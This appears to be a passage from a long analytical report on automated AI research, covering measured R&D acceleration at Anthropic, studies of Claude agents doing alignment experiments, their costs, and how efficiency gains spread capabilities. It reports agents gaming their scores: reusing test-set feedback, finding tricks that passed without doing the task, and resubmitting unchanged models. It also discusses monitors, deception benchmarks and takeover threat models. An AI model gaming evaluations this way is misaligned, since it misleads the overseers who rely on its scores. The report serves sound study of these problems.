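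Efficiency gains might relieve the shortage by themselves. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, points out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind.

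That reply works if small experiments are enough. If a company has to test its ideas at close to the scale of its best model, its experiments have to grow with that model. When it uses a doubling in efficiency to train a model with twice the effective compute, its experiments also need twice the effective compute, so it can run no more of them than before. Cunningham and his co-authors say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows in this way. Gundlach and colleagues' findings make it more likely, since some improvements that have little effect on small models greatly improve large ones.

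Automated researchers also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it evidently thinks the agents are worth the compute. But if chips are scarce, each extra agent leaves less compute for the experiments it proposes.

Anthropic has run into a different constraint, human code review, which extra chips don't remove. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote most of that code, and reviewing it became a bottleneck for people. The company's essay explains this with Amdahl's law. Anthropic has since had Claude review every proposed change too.

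### How far research has already speeded up

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work and did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

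IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's share of the work. It is awkward to have Claude grade its own share. The index also measures only who does the tasks, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but the rest determine how long the research takes, the date of the next model may hardly change.

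Measures of the pace itself have risen quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger TheZvi, says that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That figure is a minimum, so it doesn't rule out a doubling. A later system card, for a Haiku model, reported a speedup of about 1.7 times.

The newest figure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes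 METR's summary that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change, because compute growth had not accelerated. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year of work brings dates forward by 0.9 years. Under the date-shift formula, a one-off efficiency gain would have to be about elevenfold to do the same, since 15 to the power of 0.9 is about 11. If training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, methods must have improved about 34-fold in that year instead of 3-fold. These figures assume that the index tracks effective compute and that 15-fold was the right starting point for Anthropic, and either assumption could be well off. Still, if METR is even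 roughly right, faster kernels can explain very little of the speedup.

Part of the measured acceleration depends on models that the public can't use. METR's data include several that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. According to TheZvi, someone who looked only at released models could still claim that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was the same before and after it. A single jump would shorten timelines by a fixed number of months, while a faster rate would shorten them more every year. The unreleased models are the main evidence that the rate has increased.

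METR also found that staff who use the most capable internal model rate themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what they had said a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal Slack polls and interviews. By Cunningham's test, a doubling of research productivity between two models would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. But the staff were rating their own productivity, and labour is only one of the inputs to research.

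The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that something else holds research back. Putting twelve times the labour into the formula with σ = 0.5 gives 1.85 times the research effort, close to METR's figure. The match is partly luck, because the equal weights are arbitrary and the 12 applies only to the newest model. Exaggeration by the staff would also explain the gap. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

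METR's data count heavily against Naam's September argument that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, but not against his November argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published internal data on how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human would take. On real research work, these tasks are far shorter than benchmarks imply. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts predicted. Anthropic has not released comparable data. Since METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tests but less than twice as fast at research.

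Another objection concerns cost. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes compounding less likely but doesn't rule out a faster pace. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, provided that enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August.

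Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. According to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. TheZvi also expects rapid progress, but thinks some people are overreacting and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%. In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

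Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that this makes the assessment harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions on commercial grounds and argues that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The redactions also keep the methods from outside safety researchers, who could have used some of them to make their own experiments cheaper.

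## Automated alignment research: what cheap safety experiments achieved

Alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, rarely has a reliable score of the kind AlphaEvolve needs. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic picked some alignment problems that do have one and gave them to teams of Claude agents. Each agent, which they call an automated alignment researcher (AAR), thinks of an experiment, writes the code, trains a model, checks the score and decides what to try next. Anthropic published one study of these agents in April and a larger one in August, with enough figures to estimate the cost of a safety experiment run by AI agents.

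### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they study a small version in which a weak model stands in for the humans. Burns and colleagues introduced this setup, called weak-to-strong supervision, in 2023. The weak model labels the training data with many mistakes, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The strong model's performance can range from no better than the weak model's, if it copies the mistakes, to as good as if every label had been correct.

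Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between those two outcomes that the strong model covers:

PGR = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The result is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak labels, and the ceiling is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

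*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open-weight models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on this task, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23.

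Nine AARs, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace, then worked on the same problem, sharing their findings and code with one another. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. With the made-up accuracies above, the researchers' method would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' method 79.4%. The run cost about $18,000 in model queries and training compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

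The agents' work wasn't obviously cheaper than the human attempt. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days and their time cost $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers for the August study, their week cost $16,800, excluding compute. The agents got a far better result for similar money because they cost about a seventh as much per hour and worked seven times as many hours.

Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method trained the student first on the examples its teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped the data, and scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

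The agents' results depended a good deal on how the researchers set them up. Each AAR began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They also did worse when given a fixed workflow. When they could organise their own work, they tended to run a small test of an idea before committing to a full training run.

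### Whether the method worked elsewhere

The 0.97 figure probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and use the test-set scores to guide their search. Agents also sometimes found tricks that scored well without doing the intended task. The researchers disqualified those entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones.

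The methods' results on data the agents had not worked on are a better guide. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging code, where the human-tuned baseline scored about half that. Another leading method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's guesses, which were poor on code.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as a different one, which had scored 0.78. According to the summary, the team evaluated only one idea, so if the technical report is right, the team did not use the production system to test the method that scored 0.97.

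Wen and colleagues traced the failure to Sonnet 4's preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the bad labels. They had only asked the model for a one-letter choice and suspect that a richer question would have worked better. One failed trial of one method is weak evidence, but it fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the value of a training-efficiency method depended on the size of the model. If alignment methods behave the same way, cheap experiments on small models will often need expensive follow-ups.

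### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), targeted misbehaviour that ordinary users might meet. It covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating under pressure something the model otherwise treats as false), privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. It paired each failure with an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

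In each run, four Claude agents first read the literature on the failure and write a shared survey. Five AARs, now using Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stop making progress. Each proposes a method and writes it up as a short paper before seeing any results, so it can't invent the reasoning afterwards. Another copy of Claude checks the code. The AAR then trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end Nvidia GPU, and a separate program scores the trained model. The score goes on a leaderboard that all five can read, and the AAR starts again.

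The rules forbid the AARs from using test data or training the small model on answers from Claude or another stronger model. Training on those answers would be the easy way to make the small model behave well, but developers will have no better-behaved model to copy when they train the most capable one.

The score works like PGR. For each benchmark, it is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method closes:

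closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the AARs try to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each one. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gets no credit for a trick that works on only some of the benchmarks.

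The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues also scored the top method for each failure on a benchmark that the AARs had never seen, and it beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This result is more encouraging than the April production trial, although the largest of these models was small by frontier standards.

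Another check used Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method lowered the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the best possible score of 1. On deception, it lowered the rating only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, so the small model remained fairly deceptive in the auditor's new scenarios even though the agents had closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks.

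The methods also reduced ability somewhat. Anthropic's summary of the study reports fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", but according to Chen and colleagues, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected a method only when a drop was too large to be noise. With 200 test questions, that meant a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points, so the check could rule out a severe loss of ability but not a moderate one.

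The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the result to failures that researchers have already characterised well.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, which the team then implemented and used to train the model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

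The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents learned from each attempt. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, and when tests are noisy, the highest score tends to be partly luck. A researcher who could train a model, look at the result and try again for two days might do much better than one who only submits a plan.

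On deception, the size of the agents' lead depends on which human ideas they are compared with. Anthropic reports that the ideas of the six researchers who worked on the problem closed 20% of the gap on average, against 82% for the agents' winner in the run Anthropic highlights. But it puts that winner only 20% ahead of the best human idea. Both also used the same core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without pressure.

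In another test, 30 runs started from a human researcher's idea and 30 from whatever the AARs chose. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues say this suggests that current AARs may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but every run could draw on a survey of the human literature. The agents were very good at improving existing human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published approach, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

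Agents cheated here too, for example by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. An automated monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported method. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor relies partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning.

### The trial on an early Opus 4.8

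A developer would eventually want its current model to align the next one. Chen and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

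Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio is based on the number of training examples, and it compares a fix for ten known problems with a procedure that has to address many others. Sonnet 5 also chose the solution's data to raise the same Petri score used in the comparison, which favours the solution. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning used to improve models at other tasks.

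The successor was also barely stronger than the model aligning it. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. By Cunningham et al.'s conversion, two points correspond to about 1.4 times the effective compute. The trial shows that a model can do useful alignment work on another of about its own level, but not that it can supervise a much smarter one.

It is still a large improvement on April's half a point. One likely reason is that the agent experimented directly on the production model, whereas in April the researchers hoped that a method agents had found on tiny models would transfer. Outside researchers can't experiment on the production model this way, because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters or its unfinished versions.

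### What one run costs

The August figures allow a rough estimate of what one failure costs. Five AARs working for the full 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, which cost $960 at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues give for Claude's inference. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists the H200 at $4.59 an hour, so training costs $344 and the total is $1,304.

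The price of the GPU hardly changes this. At Jarvislabs' cheapest rate of $2.29, for capacity that the provider may take back, the total is about $1,130. At $10.60, which Jarvislabs says the largest cloud companies charge, it is about $1,755. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists a price between these, $3.49 for July. All these prices come from companies that rent out GPUs, so they are more useful as quotes than as a survey of the market.

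How the researcher uses the GPUs matters more. Scoring a method can take up to another half hour, which could double the GPU bill. Renting five H200s for the whole 48 hours costs $1,102 for 240 GPU-hours, including idle time while the agents read and write. That brings the total to about $2,060.

Even so, the sum is small for a safety experiment. In the same study, a single human idea took eight hours of a researcher's time, which cost $1,200 before any testing. That amount would nearly cover 150 automated ideas, including training.

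Using agents instead of people therefore saved the most money by far. The agents' inference cost $960, while human labour for 150 ideas would have cost $22,500 even at one hour each. At eight hours each it would have cost $180,000, though that is an overestimate because a person refining an idea doesn't need another eight hours for each version. No plausible saving on GPUs would be as large, since the whole GPU bill was a few hundred dollars.

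Once agents do the labour, which saving is most valuable next depends on the size of the model under study. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches, each lasting a week, on open-weight models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using twelve AARs with eight H100 GPUs each. The table shows the estimated cost of one of these searches at the same rates. The GPU figure may be somewhat high, because the H100 is older than the H200 and probably costs less to rent, but the figure excludes the extra machines that scored the results.

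| | One failure, small model | Ten failures, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 240 | 2,016 |
| Inference at $4 an hour | $960 | $8,064 |
| GPU-hours | 75 | 16,128 |
| GPUs at $4.59 an hour | $344 | $74,028 |
| GPUs as a share of the total | 26% | 90% |

For the small model, halving inference costs would cut the total by 37%, and halving training costs would cut it by 13%. For the large model, the same changes would cut the total by 5% and 45%. Faster kernels and better training methods would therefore save little on the cheapest safety experiments, but they could save much more on experiments with models closer to the frontier. Access to GPUs mostly determines which of these experiments an outside researcher can afford.

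Spending more didn't always improve safety. The search on the 72-billion-parameter model found its best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 attempts produced nothing better. At the table's rates, those 80 hours cost about $39,000. For two failures on small models, the Petri ratings improved up to about the middle of the leaderboard and hardly at all above it. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, including limits in the benchmarks and in what a small model can learn, but have not tested them.

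Rising GPU prices can also cancel out an efficiency gain. The investor Tunguz reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 had more than doubled in six weeks. His figures for the price gap between the B200 and the older H200 imply that the H200 went from about $2 to $3.15 an hour over the same period. If efficiency triples each year, offsetting the H200's increase takes nearly five months.

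### Whether evaluation becomes the bottleneck

The budget leaves out the cost of the human work that went into deciding what to measure. Before a benchmark was included in the August study, someone read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that it tested the right behaviour. With four to six benchmarks for each failure, that is 200 to 300 items per failure. If each item takes two minutes, which is a guess, the reading takes seven to ten hours and costs $1,000 to $1,500 at the study's rate for researchers. This check could cost as much as the rest of the run, and other research groups had already paid to create most of the benchmarks.

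Wen and colleagues predict that this kind of work will become the main limit on alignment research. Once agents can propose and test ideas cheaply, researchers will be short of measures that agents can optimise without fooling the people who set them. Some researchers had made a similar point about AI research in general. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 15 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought producing ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the hard part. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and the table's right-hand column supports this.

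The August study contains good evidence for the prediction. When Chen and colleagues let a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%). Three larger teams, each working on a different benchmark for disguised harmful requests, also improved on their own benchmark but gained almost nothing on average on the others, so the agents' labour, though inexpensive, was mostly wasted when they had only one test.

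A model that refuses more requests looks safer on most safety tests, so the large-model searches included a check on how often the model refused harmless ones. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, this check accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring rejected method scored more than twice as high as the best accepted one. Without the check, researchers would have reported a much better result for a model that was much less useful.

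In the August study, only choosing and checking the tests still needed people. Code review similarly became the slow part for Anthropic's engineers once Claude wrote most of the code.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the main barriers to alignment research are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which is that the capability of AI systems holds alignment research back, so productivity will rise along with the risks as the systems improve. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

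The two Anthropic studies support part of that argument. Agents could work on ten failures because dozens of researchers had spent years building public benchmarks for those failures. Sonnet 5 could work on an unfinished Opus 4.8 because Anthropic gave it the model, the chips and a testing system. A smarter agent at an institution without these resources would have achieved little. Evaluation also depends partly on institutions, since someone has to pay for new tests and a company has to be willing to act on a bad result.

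But capability matters too, since the agents improved on what people had proposed, and Claude models from a few years earlier could not have run either study. More capable agents might also ease the shortage of evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If that worked, alignment research would scale with capability rather more than the position paper predicts, although people would still have to decide whether to trust the tests.

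The forecast of a short critical period looks weaker. The August agents made fast progress because each attempt took half an hour of training, so an agent could try something and learn from the result about 30 times in two days. Some serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and Chen and colleagues expect research on these to be slower. If one round took three days, six months would allow 60 rounds, only twice as many as an August agent completed in two days. More agents could run more experiments in parallel, but they would still have to wait for the results of one round before using them in the next.

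Many alignment questions have no score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call these "fuzzy" tasks, meaning that people find the results hard to judge. A plausible example is deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe to release. They argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety case without trying to deceive anyone, and that a developer might then release a misaligned model. Cheaper experiments would give that developer more evidence but wouldn't make the evidence easier to judge. The August study acknowledges that it avoids this problem by covering only failures that have benchmarks.

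### The same loop for capability research

Nothing in these loops is specific to safety. An engineer who replaced the deception benchmarks with maths tests could run the same agents to make a model better at maths, and Karpathy's autoresearch already uses such a loop to make language models predict text better. Even weak-to-strong supervision is hard to classify as safety or capabilities research, because a method that helps a model learn to judge maths and code from unreliable labels would be useful both for controlling a smarter model and for building a more capable one. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so capability researchers can use it too.

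Whether this leaves the balance between alignment and capabilities unchanged depends on how many problems on each side have a good score. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues, a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team suspects that alignment has fewer tasks where an agent can safely learn from the outcome. A developer can test a faster kernel by running and timing it, but testing directly whether a powerful model would seize control of a data centre would require giving it a real chance to do so.

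The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary work in biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Weak evaluation would also slow the automation of capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it. But he warns that mistakes in alignment may matter more than mistakes in other fields, and that better evaluation may arrive only after AI progress has used up much of the time that alignment research needed.

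## Who gains when training gets cheaper: the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

An outside researcher who wants to experiment on an unfinished frontier model, as Anthropic's agents did, has to train a model of that quality. Efficiency gains make this cheaper every year, but the same gains let Anthropic train a better model for the same money, so by the time the outsider reaches today's frontier, the frontier will have advanced. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of who gains what. A shorter version appeared at the AI conference AAAI (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025).

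### From money to performance

A developer spends a sum of money, i, on training compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations, b, the money buys. The efficiency of the algorithms, f_a, determines what performance, p, the developer gets out of those operations:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency. They use "performance" to mean something directly measurable, such as a model's error in predicting text, and "capability" to mean something the model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. They assume that a model gains a capability when its performance passes a certain level.

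As chips and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less money. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more actors can afford that level. A given sum also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Both effects describe the same change in the relationship between spending and performance, so a faster kernel that everyone can use produces both.

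The basic model assumes that everyone keeps their spending constant, gets the same efficiency gains and uses only models they have trained themselves. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the model's implications are easier to see if we start by accepting all three.

### A tenfold gain

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on its largest training run, a rich outside group spends $10 million and a university team spends $100,000. At first, $1 million buys one unit of effective compute. Then training becomes ten times more efficient for all of them.

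| | Budget | Effective compute before | Effective compute after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $100 million | 100 | 1,000 |
| Outside group | $10 million | 10 | 100 |
| University team | $100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The outside group can now afford to train a model as good as the laboratory's old one. If the old model deceived its users, the group can train its own version, change the training data and look for the cause of the deception.

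But suppose a new danger, such as the ability to hide a plan from a monitoring system, appears at 500 units. Nobody could train a model with that ability before the efficiency gain, and afterwards only the laboratory can. The outside group would need a further fivefold gain, and the university team a 500-fold one. The original gain brought the outside group up to the old frontier, but it also created a danger that the group cannot study on a model of its own.

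GPT-3 followed the same pattern. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train it in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By 2023, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million and had mathematics and coding abilities that earlier models lacked.

Some models could be dangerous even though they take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues point out that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. An outside group could afford to study a danger of this kind as soon as it appeared.

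For everything else, the model implies a waiting time. If the laboratory spends R times as much as the outsider, and compute efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the outsider reaches any given level

lag = ln(R) / ln(g) years

after the laboratory does. Threefold yearly progress in methods and 1.4-fold progress in hardware give a g of about 4. The outside group is then 20 months behind, and the university team is five years behind.

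If automated engineering doubled g to 8, and everyone shared the improvements, these lags would shrink to 13 months and 40 months. A single tenfold jump would bring the next capability forward for everyone, but it would not shorten the time outsiders wait after the laboratory reaches it.

### Using the lead for defence

The laboratory's lead gives other people time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a "critical period", and think governments should plan to use it. Developers would test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities and share the results with governments, which could then restrict access to what an attacker would need. If tests showed that models were starting to help people design pathogens, for example, governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their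 orders.

Laboratories could also use their better models for defence, for instance to find software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. Even if everyone's models eventually became equally good, a laboratory could run many more copies.

Using the strongest models for defence works less well where attack is easier. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Companies may also have no commercial reason to build defences, in which case governments would have to pay for them. And if the strongest models are hard to control, using them for defence adds to the danger. A careful laboratory might decide not to deploy such a model, but cheaper training would eventually let someone less careful build one.

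A shorter lag therefore lets outside researchers study a new danger sooner, but it also gives society less time to prepare. As a compromise, Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers be cautious about publishing the parameters of advanced models and give responsible researchers controlled access instead. Those researchers could then study the danger immediately while everyone else waited. However, the developer would probably decide who counts as responsible, and might exclude its critics.

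### When gains are unequal

According to Pilz and colleagues, investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the companies that were already spending the most. Large developers also keep some efficiency gains private. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. In the example, if only the laboratory got the tenfold gain, it would have a hundred times the outside group's effective compute instead of ten times.

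Much of what automated engineering has achieved so far is of this kind, including the tiling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google. Pilz and colleagues had already written in a 2023 footnote that if models became good enough at research on hardware or algorithms, large developers could deploy them as automated workers and improve their own efficiency further.

Some gains only work on large models, so they favour rich developers even when everyone knows about them. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations by whether they depend on scale. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs.

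They estimate from published results that the transformer has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models have one of 7 to 11, and they class both as helping mainly at large scale. Layer normalisation, which stabilises training, and rotary position embeddings, which encode each word's position, work at any scale, but each has a CEG of only about 1.7.

If the laboratory's tenfold gain were only twofold at the outside group's scale, the group would go from 10 units to 20. It would still have only a fifth of what the laboratory had before the gain, so the access effect would have helped it little.

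The team's own experiments support this only weakly. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two supposedly scale-dependent techniques made the smaller model worse. With one of them, sparse attention, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same error. On the larger model, both techniques had roughly no net effect, so the penalty disappeared with size but no benefit appeared. The team could not afford larger runs and did not test mixture-of-experts models.

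One of their results even suggests the opposite. They combined FlashAttention with the two techniques that are supposed to work at any scale and got a CEG of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger one. If that trend continued, small developers would benefit most from these techniques, but two model sizes are too few to tell. The stronger evidence for scale dependence is still the finding by Gundlach and Fogelson's team that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

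Scale may also determine who finds the next big innovation. In the guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of Sanderson's co-authors, guesses that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. A group that can only test ideas on small models might reject such an innovation as useless. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use hundreds of high-end GPUs, far more than independent researchers can get.

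Josephson also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who says that companies put all their efficiency gains into training smarter models and usually end up spending more. If he is right, large developers will get the full benefit of the performance effect.

DeepSeek shows that a developer with fewer chips can still get close to the frontier. The final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about the same or worse. DeepSeek used mixture of experts and other methods that work best at scale, so it still needed far more compute than an outside researcher has. But its models are open-weight, so outsiders benefit from these methods even though they could not have used them themselves.

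### Whether cheap models catch up

Pilz and colleagues allow that followers can catch up in one case, when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns have much the same effect on language models in general.

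Their argument starts from a standard formula for a language model's loss, L, its error in predicting text, after training with C FLOP:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, but the rest of the loss shrinks by 30% each time effective compute grows tenfold, since 10^(−0.155) is 0.70. If two developers both get the tenfold gain, the gap between their losses also shrinks by 30%. The laboratory in the earlier example would still have ten times the outside group's effective compute, but a smaller lead in predicting text.

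Gundlach and colleagues then assume that the laboratory and a "meek" developer both start by spending $1,000, but only the laboratory increases its spending, 3.6-fold a year. Both share all progress in hardware and algorithms, so the laboratory's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and the meek developer's about 4-fold. Under these assumptions, the gap in loss between them grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. By the tenth year the laboratory is spending about $340 million, yet the gap is less than half of its maximum.

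However, the same assumptions imply that the meek developer takes 1.9 times as long as the laboratory to reach any given level. It matches the laboratory's fifth-year model nearly five years late and its tenth-year model more than nine years late. The wait grows even as the gap in loss shrinks, and the wait matters more than the gap to people who want to study a danger that first appears at the frontier.

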